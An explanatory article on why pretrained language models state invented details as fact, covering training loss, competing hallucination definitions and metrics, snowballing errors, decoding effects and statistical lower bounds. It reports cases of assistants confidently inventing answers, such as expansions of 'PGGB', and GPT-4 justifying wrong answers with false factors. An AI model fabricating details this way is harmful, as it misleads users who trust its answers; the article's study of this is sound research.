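# Why pretrained language models state invented details as fact, and whether fine-tuning corrects them

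## How these models are trained and what counts as an invented detail

A large language model is a program that writes text by estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do many systems that summarize or translate documents. All of them sometimes state a specific detail as fact when it has no basis, such as a stranger's birthday, a book nobody wrote or a landmark that does not exist. Researchers usually call this hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports how three popular assistants responded when asked what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and the third named an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

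Language models state invented details as fact because of how they learn. How common the problem looks depends heavily on what a researcher counts as an invented detail.

### From raw text to an assistant

Language models process text as tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole common word and otherwise a fragment of a rarer one, and each model has a fixed stock of them. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in the stock as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

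p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the bar means "given". The software generates text by picking a token according to the probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. A model in which each token depends on all the text before it is called autoregressive. Most current chat assistants are autoregressive.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each position in a very large corpus of web pages, books and other writing. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Nobody marks the sentences as true or false. The result is a base model.

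The other family, sequence-to-sequence models, has an encoder that processes a complete input text and a decoder that writes an output text from the result. The design suits translation and summarization, where input and output are separate texts. Developers often pretrain these models by damaging a passage, for example by blanking out stretches of it, and training the model to restore it. In this training, Google's T5 writes only the missing stretches, while Facebook's BART writes the whole restored passage.

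The two families differ less than one might expect in how they invent details. The decoder also writes token by token, and when a date of birth is blanked out of an obituary, it is trained to fill the blank with a date even if the rest of the obituary doesn't determine which one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of its training text, not from producing one word at a time.

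A base model continues text. Fine-tuning trains it further to perform tasks, using a much smaller set of examples such as questions with good answers, articles with summaries, or records with descriptions. As in pretraining, the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in each example. An autoregressive model can learn these paired tasks too, if the input and output are joined into one text with the input first.

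Reinforcement learning, usually the last stage for chat assistants, uses scores instead of example answers. The model writes replies, and the scores come from human raters, a second model that imitates those raters, or an automatic check of the final answer. Training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers often call everything after pretraining "post-training", and one of its usual aims is to reduce hallucination.

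### A restaurant record

A small task shows most of what is at issue. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, collected some 50,000 pairs of restaurant records and descriptions from crowd workers. Each record lists three to eight attributes, such as name, food, price range, area and a nearby landmark, and a model trained on the pairs has to turn a new record into a sentence or two. Take a made-up record of the same kind:

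name: The Lantern; food: Italian; area: riverside

A fine-tuned model might turn this record into "The Lantern is a cheap Italian restaurant by the riverside, near the Old Mill." The record contains no price or landmark, and the town has no Old Mill.

Some of the real data contains more invented detail than this example. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reprints a pair from the same dataset. The record lists English food and a cheap price range, but the crowd worker wrote "delicious Tuscan Beef for the cheap price of £10.50".

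For every detail in the output, we can ask whether the input supports it and whether it is true. The answers vary independently, and the table shows all four combinations. For one row, we assume that the restaurant has moved away from the river and nobody has updated the record.

| Detail in the output | Does the record support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "Italian" | Yes | Yes |
| "by the riverside" | Yes | No, if the restaurant has moved |
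| "cheap" | No | Yes, if meals there do cost little |
| "near the Old Mill" | No | No |

Someone who has only the record can tell whether it supports the sentence, but not whether the sentence is true. A resident of the town who hasn't seen the record can judge only whether the sentence is true. A checker using the record therefore accepts the outdated address and objects to "cheap", while a checker who knows the town objects to the address and accepts "cheap". Both object to the Old Mill because it is unsupported and false.

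"Cheap" and "near the Old Mill" are unsupported details, meaning specific statements that the input neither states nor implies. Whether the model invented them depends on where they came from. If the pretraining corpus included a review praising The Lantern's low prices, the model may have recalled "cheap" from it, and the detail would be unsupported but not invented. If "cheap" appeared only because descriptions of Italian restaurants often contain the word, it was a guess that happened to be right. The sentence is identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as a search of the training text or a look at the model's probabilities. The probabilities help only as far as the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time.

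### Contradicting the input and adding to it

An intrinsic error contradicts the input, while an extrinsic error adds information that the input doesn't contain. The model's phrase "near the Old Mill" is an extrinsic error. If the model had called The Lantern a Japanese restaurant, that error would be intrinsic. The terms spread from research on summarization, chiefly through *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020).

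People make both kinds of error too. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, print a record that puts a coffee shop named Cotto at the riverside, with a crowd worker's description that puts it in the city centre. For restaurant texts they sort errors into added attributes, wrong values and missing attributes, and combine the counts into a slot error rate, where a slot is one attribute in the record:

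slot error rate = (added + missing + wrong value) / number of slots

A wrong value is an intrinsic error, and an added attribute is an extrinsic error. A missing attribute is neither, since leaving out "Italian" invents nothing. The slot error rate counts all three, so it can mislead readers who take it as a measure of invention. One generator that Dušek and colleagues trained on the original data had a slot error rate of 4.27%, of which 4.11 percentage points were omissions and only 0.14 were additions. Their script checks only for the dataset's own attributes, so it would presumably miss an invented jazz band.

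The boundary between the two kinds of error has moved since 2020. Maynez and colleagues define an intrinsic error as one that misuses material from the document, whether or not it contradicts the document. One of their systems, given an article about the race for London mayor, produced the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan, London and the office of mayor all appear in the article, so the error is intrinsic under this definition. But the article only fails to confirm that Khan had ever held the post, which is weaker than denying it, so a strict test for contradiction might classify the phrase as an addition.

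*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead calls an error extrinsic when the output is inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic when it is inconsistent with the input. Its intrinsic category includes statements the input merely fails to support. This makes "near the Old Mill" hard to classify. The record does not support it, which suggests an intrinsic error, but the record does not refute it either, and being neither supported nor refuted is part of the paper's description of extrinsic errors. Kalai and colleagues (2025) use "extrinsic" for contradictions of the training data or of external reality. An "extrinsic hallucination rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers compared the output with. For tracing a model's output back to its input, the most useful distinction is between contradicting the input and adding to it.

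### Hard cases

Suppose the model had written that The Lantern serves pasta. The record doesn't mention pasta, but Italian restaurants nearly always serve it. Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as invented, and most readers would probably accept pasta as an inference. But some details are easier to infer than others. One crowd worker in the data of Novikova and colleagues described a French restaurant as "providing wine and cheese", which is likely but not in the record. Workers also often wrote "restaurant" where the record gave no type of establishment. The Tuscan beef at an English pub is much harder to infer and comes close to contradicting the record, and £10.50 gives an exact figure where the record has only a vague word.

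"Truffle ravioli" would clearly be an invented detail for The Lantern. So would "cheap". Even if most riverside Italian restaurants were cheap, the record would make "cheap" likely without implying it. Whether "pasta" counts as invented is a judgment, and two annotators with different thresholds will report different rates for the same outputs.

A model can copy its input faithfully and still be wrong. If the restaurant has moved, a model that writes "by the riverside" gives the wrong location, but it has added nothing and the error is in the record. If the model instead writes "in the city center", correctly, from a web page in its pretraining corpus, the statement is true but counts as an intrinsic error because it contradicts the record. Bang and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the Games took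 place according to the document, and the answer "Paris" counts as hallucinated. Their definition also excludes some false statements. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games, the answer is out of date but is not a hallucination.

The Mars example is easy to judge because it includes the words "according to the document". Without them, it is less clear which source should prevail, and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) centers on that problem. In its opening example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on open question answering may not, because it is true. The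 paper concludes that any verdict depends on a reference world (what counts as true for the task), a view (which part of that world the model has access to) and a conflict policy (which source prevails when sources disagree). An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. A claim may also be judged "unknown", which does not count as a hallucination.

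That last provision matters a good deal for invented details. If the reference world is only the record, the truth of "cheap" and "near the Old Mill" is unknown. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, neither would be a hallucination unless the evaluator also specifies that the record is complete or uses the actual town as the reference world. As intended, the framework makes evaluators state such assumptions, but they still have to decide which ones to make.

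Requested fiction is a simpler case. A user who asks for a short story set at The Lantern wants details like the Old Mill. The model has still invented the mill, and the record does not support it, but the story does not present it as fact, so there is no error. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the general point that what counts as a hallucination depends on the task and the expected scope of the output. "Invented" describes where a detail came from, and an invented detail is a mistake only if the text is presented as true.

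A request can also presuppose something nonexistent, such as "Describe the view from the Old Mill" when no such mill exists. The input mentions the place, so a reply that mentions it is in a sense supported, but any details about the view are invented. The right reply rejects the premise. Bang and colleagues test for this with questions about invented entities, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, which the model in their example describes as known for its unique collections. Liu and colleagues use Freedonia, the fictional country of a Marx Brothers film. When a model supplies a capital even though the country is described as fictional in a retrieved document, they label the capital false and an added population figure unknown.

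A model can abstain, or decline to answer, and still state false or invented details in the same reply. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of nonexistent concepts, includes a manual check of 64 replies in which models abstained. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about related concepts, and in 11 of those, some of the information was wrong or referred to things that do not exist. A scorer who counts all 64 replies as abstentions misses those 11. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that abstention needs to be judged for individual claims as well as whole replies.

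### What different studies count

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) states that the choice of definition "directly shapes what a benchmark measures". Researchers also disagree about the word "hallucination", though this does less damage than their differences in counting. Some object that the word likens a program to a person who misperceives. They prefer "confabulation", which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses for answers that vary arbitrarily between samples, or "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech indifferent to truth.

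Kalai and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a confident, plausible falsehood. In their experiment, the hallucination rate is the share of all 4,326 test questions answered incorrectly. Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if the source document doesn't support some part of it, even if that part is true.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Their measure therefore captures damage to existing knowledge. A base model's rate is zero by definition, however many birthdays it makes up, because it has no earlier correct answers to lose.

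Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall from the firm Artificial Analysis, leave correct answers out of the denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong / (partly correct + wrong + abstained)

The rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a fully correct one. The table compares the four, and its last column uses the example of The Lantern again, still assuming that its meals are cheap.

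| Study | What counts | Out of what | Does a true but unsupported "cheap" count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues (2026) | A wrong answer | All questions | No |
| Maynez and colleagues | A summary with any unsupported stretch | All summaries | Yes |
| Kaplan and colleagues | A wrong answer that was right before fine-tuning | Questions the model consistently answered correctly beforehand | No |
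| Jackson and colleagues | A wrong answer | Questions without a fully correct answer | No |

The same replies can produce very different hallucination rates depending on the denominator. In the November 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate covers only the remaining 61% of questions, so the model gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. The 81% is therefore not directly comparable to a rate that Kalai and colleagues computed over all questions.

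The measures can also move in different directions. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 30% over all questions and 50% by the formula of Jackson and colleagues. Further training then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, and nothing else changes. The first rate stays at 30% because the model still gives 30 wrong answers. The second rises to 75% because only 40 questions now lack a correct answer. By the definition of Kaplan and colleagues, the rate is zero because the model has lost no earlier correct answer. Liu and colleagues ask what is being measured when a technique is reported to "reduce hallucinations by 40%", and with numbers like these, readers can't tell from the percentage alone.

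## Why a likely continuation need not be a true one

Pretraining lowers a single number, the cross-entropy loss. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum in brackets, while one to which it gave 1% adds about 4.6 to the total before averaging (with natural logarithms, which all the figures below use). Only the model's probabilities and the writer's words enter the formula. It has no separate term for whether the words are true.

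### Matching how often writers say something

Take restaurant descriptions that mention a price, and suppose that they say cheap, moderate or expensive in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that gives the three words exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.03 on the price word. A model that puts 0.98 on "cheap" and 0.01 on each of the others has an average loss of 2.31, because it pays heavily whenever a writer chose another word. No assignment beats the writers' own shares. More generally, the average loss has two parts:

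average loss = H(p_data) + KL(p_data ‖ p_model)

The entropy part of the loss reflects how much writers vary, and training cannot change it. The other part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers' frequencies, and it is zero only when the two match. Whether a restaurant is cheap affects the loss only through what people write. If a writer chose "inexpensive", the probability the model put on "cheap" lowers the loss no more than the probability it put on "expensive".

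Removing false statements from the corpus would not solve this. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that training on error-free text still leads to errors, and they derive a minimum error rate, covered in the next section, for facts that follow no pattern. They acknowledge that some models never err, such as one that always answers "I don't know" or one that only recites documents from an error-free corpus. But both fit the distribution of text badly, because the first would have a very high loss on ordinary prose and the second would give almost no probability to any document it had not seen.

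Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested whether training on more reliable text would reduce invented details. They continued the pretraining of a base model, whose corpus may have included rumors and fake news, on Wikipedia alone. Before and after this training, they had the model continue short prompts and counted the named entities, such as people and places, that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. (A true name that the article omits also counts as an error.) The error rate was 52.4% before and 52.5% after.

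Two changes to the training had a larger effect. Adding the article's title to each sentence, which made clear who "he" or "she" was, cut the rate to 34.4%. Computing the loss only on the second half of each sentence, where a wrong word is more likely to make the sentence false, brought it down to 31.6%. Both changes focused the training on tokens that convey facts, but the model was still trained to predict whatever the writer had written.

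### Naming a price without knowing it

The record for The Lantern gives no price. Suppose that 60% of descriptions of similar restaurants mention one, in the shares given above. A model that has learned these frequencies and knows nothing else about The Lantern will name a price 60% of the time. If it mentioned prices only 10% of the time, its average loss on the choice between mentioning and omitting a price would rise from 0.67 to 1.42.

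If actual prices follow the same shares, a sampled price is right with probability

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38

Always choosing the most likely price, "cheap", is right with probability 0.5. A description usually contains several details, and the chance that all of them are right shrinks quickly as their number grows. Five independent guesses that are each right with probability 0.5 are all right about 3% of the time. If each is right with probability 0.38, all five are right less than 1% of the time.

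Assuming that actual prices follow the writers' shares can overstate the model's accuracy, because reviewers may mention prices mostly when they are low. If the true shares were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, "cheap" would be right only 30% of the time, and sampling would be right 33% of the time.

The model guesses details that the writers of its training text usually knew. People who wrote that a restaurant was cheap had usually eaten there or seen the menu. Those who didn't know the price mostly left it out without saying they didn't know, so the corpus contains many confident statements about prices and few admissions of ignorance. The model learns how often prices appear and how people phrase them, but it lacks the knowledge that led people to mention them. A model could learn to mention only the prices in its input if its training examples consistently did the same, but many fine-tuning examples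 do not, as a later section explains.

The model's sentence also reads as though someone who knew the restaurant had written it, and readers seem to rate it more favorably for that. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarizes a 2026 study by the university's communication scientists, in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a Penn State study in which people were more likely to trust a more conversational chatbot even when it was wrong.

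### Treating its own output as evidence

Once the model has written "cheap", it conditions everything it writes next on text that includes that word. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a game with two boxes to explain why this leads to wrong conclusions. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert has been told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model fitted to records of the expert's games learns to predict, correctly, that the expert will open each box half the time and always find the prize.

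Now the model plays without being told where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, conditions on that choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty. The real chance is one half. The two cases look like this:

P(prize | the expert opens box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The "do" notation, which comes from the study of causation, marks an action that was chosen without knowledge of the hidden state and so gives no information about it. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should treat its own outputs as such actions and reserve ordinary conditioning for what comes from outside. They use the term "self-delusions" for the errors that come from failing to do so.

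The same thing can happen with The Lantern. Suppose that writers mention students in 40% of descriptions of cheap restaurants, 10% of descriptions of moderate ones and none of expensive ones. If a human reviewer wrote "cheap", the right probability for a remark about students is 40%. If the model wrote "cheap" as a guess, the restaurant is still only 50% likely to be cheap and 30% likely to be moderate, so the right probability is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 23%. An ordinary language model uses 40% in both cases, because the text is identical. Inventing a price therefore makes the model more likely to invent a remark about students, which in turn makes the price look better supported.

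Ortega and colleagues also point out that sampling an action from such a model is equivalent to drawing a hidden state at random and then acting like an expert who knows that state. In the restaurant example, the model in effect picks one of the many restaurants that would fit the record and describes it as confidently as a regular customer would.

Their argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge that the problem disappears if the input already contains what the expert knew. For example, if a model writes "cheap" because the record lists a low price, it doesn't infer anything false from having written that word.

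### How an early error spreads

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. They expected that a model could not work out these answers in the single step it takes to produce one token. Yet GPT-4 began its response with yes or no 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.40% of the time. On average, GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%.

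Both models then justified their wrong answers. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a new session, for instance whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false claims as wrong and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Much of the false supporting detail therefore seems to have come from the earlier yes or no rather than from missing knowledge. However, the second test contained only false claims, so a model inclined to reject any claim would also have scored well, and the 87% may overstate what GPT-4 knew.

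Asking the models to reason step by step before answering eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Many newer assistants reason before answering by default, so a premature yes or no is less of a problem. But mistakes within the reasoning also lead to more mistakes. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers came with a snowballed error.

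Zhang and colleagues attribute snowballing to training on continuations that are consistent with the preceding text. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) instead describes it as a strengthening of learned associations. For example, a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely even where the name is wrong. The two accounts are compatible because learning both kinds of regularity lowers the loss.

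False text in the prompt has a similar effect. When Lee and colleagues gave models a false opening sentence instead of a true one, the named-entity error rate rose by 4 percentage points in their smallest model (126 million parameters) and by 7 points in their largest (530 billion). Larger models are presumably better at continuing in the manner of the prompt, even when the prompt is false.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reports a similar trend within long answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. In that model, 29% of claims after a supported claim were unsupported, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one.

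Hard topics could produce this clustering without any snowballing, because a model that knows little about a subject will make several mistakes about it. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the comparison using only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. Difficulty could still explain the clustering in answers where one part of the topic is harder than the rest.

A further experiment changed the model's probabilities between an unsupported claim and the next claim. Where the model diverged sharply from a stronger model, the experiment reduced the probability of tokens on which the two models' disagreement was far from its average. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, which is better evidence that the text after an error helps cause the next one. But the stronger model guided the changes, so some of its knowledge may have carried over, even though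 the method held the average disagreement fixed.

Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable needs qualification. On one set of questions, the share of unsupported claims rose over the course of an answer from 11% to about 28% for the largest Qwen3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, and from 63% to 72% for the smallest. The large model's rate rose more relative to its starting value (153% versus 14%), but it was still far below the small model's at the end.

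### What decoding changes

Decoding is the procedure that selects tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, and sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Developers often adjust the sampling with a temperature T:

p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σ p(v)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens v. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a temperature near 0 approaches greedy decoding, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and a high one makes them more equal. For The Lantern's price, a sampled guess is right with probability 0.42 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.38 at 1 and 0.36 at 2. At very high temperatures it approaches one third. No setting gets above 0.5, because the probabilities contain no information about this particular restaurant.

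*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that decoding methods that seek the most probable text, such as greedy decoding, produce bland or repetitive output. It introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. This removes the many tokens that are individually very unlikely and often make no sense, but it does not select for truth. With p set to 0.8, for example, the model would never call The Lantern expensive, even if that were true.

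Lee and colleagues found that their largest model had a named-entity error rate of 33.3% with top-p sampling at 0.9 and 20.9% with greedy decoding, though greedy decoding made the text far more repetitive. Greedy decoding still produced errors, including a plausible mix-up in which the model credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, instead of Nicholas Sparks.

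They proposed a compromise called factual-nucleus sampling, which narrows the choice as a sentence proceeds:

pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how quickly the choice narrows, and ω is the minimum value. The reasoning is that almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, but few continuations are true after "Samuel Witwer's father is". With p and λ at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the value falls to 0.3 by the twelfth token and returns to 0.9 at the next sentence. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, these settings reduced the error rate from 52.4% to 42.1%. Greedy decoding had a slightly lower error rate of 39.9%, but it produced much more repetition.

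These figures are rates per named entity. A count of all invented details can favor the other method. In the restaurant example, the model is more likely to mention a price than to omit it, so if it always takes the more likely option, it mentions a price every time. The table gives the expected results for 100 restaurants that the model knows nothing about.

| Whether to mention a price | Which price | Prices named | Right | Wrong |
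|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Sampled | 60 | 23 | 37 |
| Sampled | Likeliest | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Likeliest | Likeliest | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Always taking the likelier option gives the highest number of both correct and wrong prices. In real text, the decision to mention a price is spread over many tokens and phrasings, so no model would follow the table exactly.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, found a similar tension when testing 35 models on questions about documents in their input. Some questions asked about people, things or entries that weren't in the documents, and Roig counted wrong answers to these as fabrication. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but most models fabricated less at higher temperatures. Perhaps, when a guess is the likeliest reply, a model guesses every time at temperature 0, while sampling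 at a higher temperature sometimes produces the reply that the answer isn't there. DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception on one type of hardware, where it fabricated answers to 6.35% of these questions at temperature 0 and 8.43% at 0.7.

The usual advice to lower the temperature for factual work is therefore only partly right. A low temperature helps when the most likely answer is true, but it makes the error more consistent when that answer is false. For that reason, the survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists low-temperature sampling among the possible causes of hallucination. Temperature also has little effect on the kind of snowballing that Zhang and colleagues studied, where error rates stayed similarly high at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 0.9.

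### When the decoder follows its expectations over the input

At each step, the decoder of a sequence-to-sequence model computes p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x), where x is the input and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ is the output so far. The loss falls whenever the decoder predicts the next word well, whichever of the two the prediction came from. Many words in a restaurant description are predictable from the words before them. The decoder therefore also learns what descriptions usually say, regardless of the record. These expectations are its language prior, and Bayes' rule separates them from the evidence in the input:

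p(y | x) ∝ p(y) × p(x | y)

The first factor is the prior, and the second measures how well the input fits a given output. A decoder does not calculate the two separately, but the formula shows how they trade off. If the record does not include a price, the second factor is the same for all three prices, so the prior alone determines which is most likely. Suppose instead that the record lists a high price, but the model has learned only a weak link between that entry and the word "expensive", so the entry only doubles the word's weight. The probabilities become 0.42 for "cheap", 0.25 for "moderate" and 0.33 for "expensive", and greedy decoding still produces "cheap". If the link were strong enough to multiply the weight by ten, "expensive" would be the most likely word, with a probability of 0.71. A strong prior can therefore cause both kinds of error, adding a price that the record lacks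 and contradicting one that it contains.

One of the summarizers Maynez and colleagues tested produced the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This might be an example of a likely but false continuation, since "former London mayor" is common in news reports, but the output alone cannot establish whether the model wrote it for that reason. Lee and colleagues note that many summarizers built on BART still make factual errors, even though BART was pretrained to restore damaged text.

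Autoregressive models face the same competition when the input comes first in the text, and the evidence for it there is somewhat more direct. *MemoReason* (2026) compares questions about factual material with questions about fully fictitious material, where knowledge from pretraining cannot help. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 69.7% of the factual questions correctly and 66.5% of the fictitious ones, and the gap hardly changed with temperature. This suggests that knowledge from pretraining contributes a little even when the model should be working from the text it was given, although a gap of only three points also means that the model mostly did use that text.

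The input can also lose influence as it gets longer. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) hid 16 labeled values in novels and asked models to retrieve them. As the text grew from 8,000 to a million tokens, the entropy of the first answer token rose from 0.02 to 0.37, so the prediction became less certain even though the answer was still in the input. At temperature 1, this barely affected which sampling method worked best. At temperature 1.5 with a million tokens of text, methods that strictly exclude unlikely tokens retrieved 73% to 78% of the values, top-p retrieved 59%, and unrestricted sampling retrieved 48%.

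## Facts that follow no pattern and the minimum rate of error

Anyone who understands numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523, even if nobody has written that down, but no rule gives a stranger's birthday. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) call the first kind of fact systematic and the second arbitrary. They see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, because it can learn the rule behind them from examples. A model can only guess at an arbitrary fact it has never seen.

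The main example in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews called it divine. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but a model that uses such predictions to write whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write false ones.

Kalai and Vempala derive a minimum rate of false statements for models that predict text well, and Kalai and colleagues (2025) extend the result to questions and to models that can abstain. In both papers, the minimum depends mainly on how many facts the training text contains exactly once.

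### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose that someone reads ten sentences, each giving one person's birthday. Ana's comes up three times, Ben's and Chloe's twice each, and Dev's, Emi's and Farah's once each. The reader wants to know how likely the next such sentence is to be about someone new. The Good–Turing estimate is

people seen exactly once / sentences read = 3/10

This works because each of the ten sentences can be treated as the new one and compared with the other nine. Removing the sentence about Dev leaves nine that don't mention Dev, while removing one of the sentences about Ana leaves others that still mention Ana. Three of the ten sentences are about a person the other nine don't mention, so the chance that an eleventh sentence is about someone new should be about 30%.

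The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Ten sentences are far too few for a reliable estimate. With a million independent sentences, the estimate falls within 0.6 percentage points of the true chance at least 99% of the time, according to an error bound that Kalai and colleagues use.

They call this share the singleton rate, while Kalai and Vempala call nearly the same quantity the monofact rate. It is a share of sentences rather than people, so it is 30% in the example even though half of the six people appear only once.

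This distinction affects whether a bigger corpus would help. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, a constant fraction of entities appear exactly once however much the collection grows. That is a fraction of entities, so the singleton rate can still fall if new entities turn up more and more rarely. Neither paper measures the rate in a real corpus.

### From unseen facts to false statements

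Kalai and Vempala's argument has five premises:

1. The training documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and each contains at most one fact.
2. Everything the documents state is true.
3. Among plausible statements of the relevant type, false ones vastly outnumber true ones.
4. Given the training data, all the statements that did not appear in it are equally likely to be true.
5. The model is calibrated over facts. If it produces each of a group of statements with probability z, those statements have an average probability of z in real text.

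Calibration here applies to the claims a text makes, regardless of wording. A model that predicts each word from the previous two can have well-calibrated word probabilities and still write mostly gibberish.

Now suppose that the monofact rate is 20%. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the facts in future text will be ones that the training data lacked. To match real text, a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen. By the fourth premise, it cannot tell which of these are true, and by the third, nearly all of them are false. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements. (An unseen statement can still turn out to be true, as the next section explains.)

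The full result holds with probability at least 99% for any training method:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration runs from 0 to 1. The ratio is the number of true statements of the relevant type divided by the number of plausible false ones. It is tiny for sentences about lunch, because a person, a date, a food and a place can be combined in many wrong ways. Birthdays have only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the formula sets no minimum unless the monofact rate is above 82%. The 2025 theorem gives a much stronger lower bound for birthdays.

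Kalai and Vempala also show that this minimum could not be much higher. They describe a model that memorizes every training fact and spreads a total probability equal to the monofact rate evenly over all unseen statements. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

### Writing valid text and recognizing it

Kalai and colleagues reach a similar result by a more general route. They compare writing text with a test that they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take the test. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise labels it an error. For every base model trained on error-free data,

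err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly.
- V is the set of valid plausible texts and E the set of plausible errors. The bars give the number of texts in each.
- δ concerns the texts that the model rates above 1/|E|. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives them and their total probability in the training distribution.

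One of the two ways a model can fail the test is to assign an error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so this probability is more than twice the error's share of the test.

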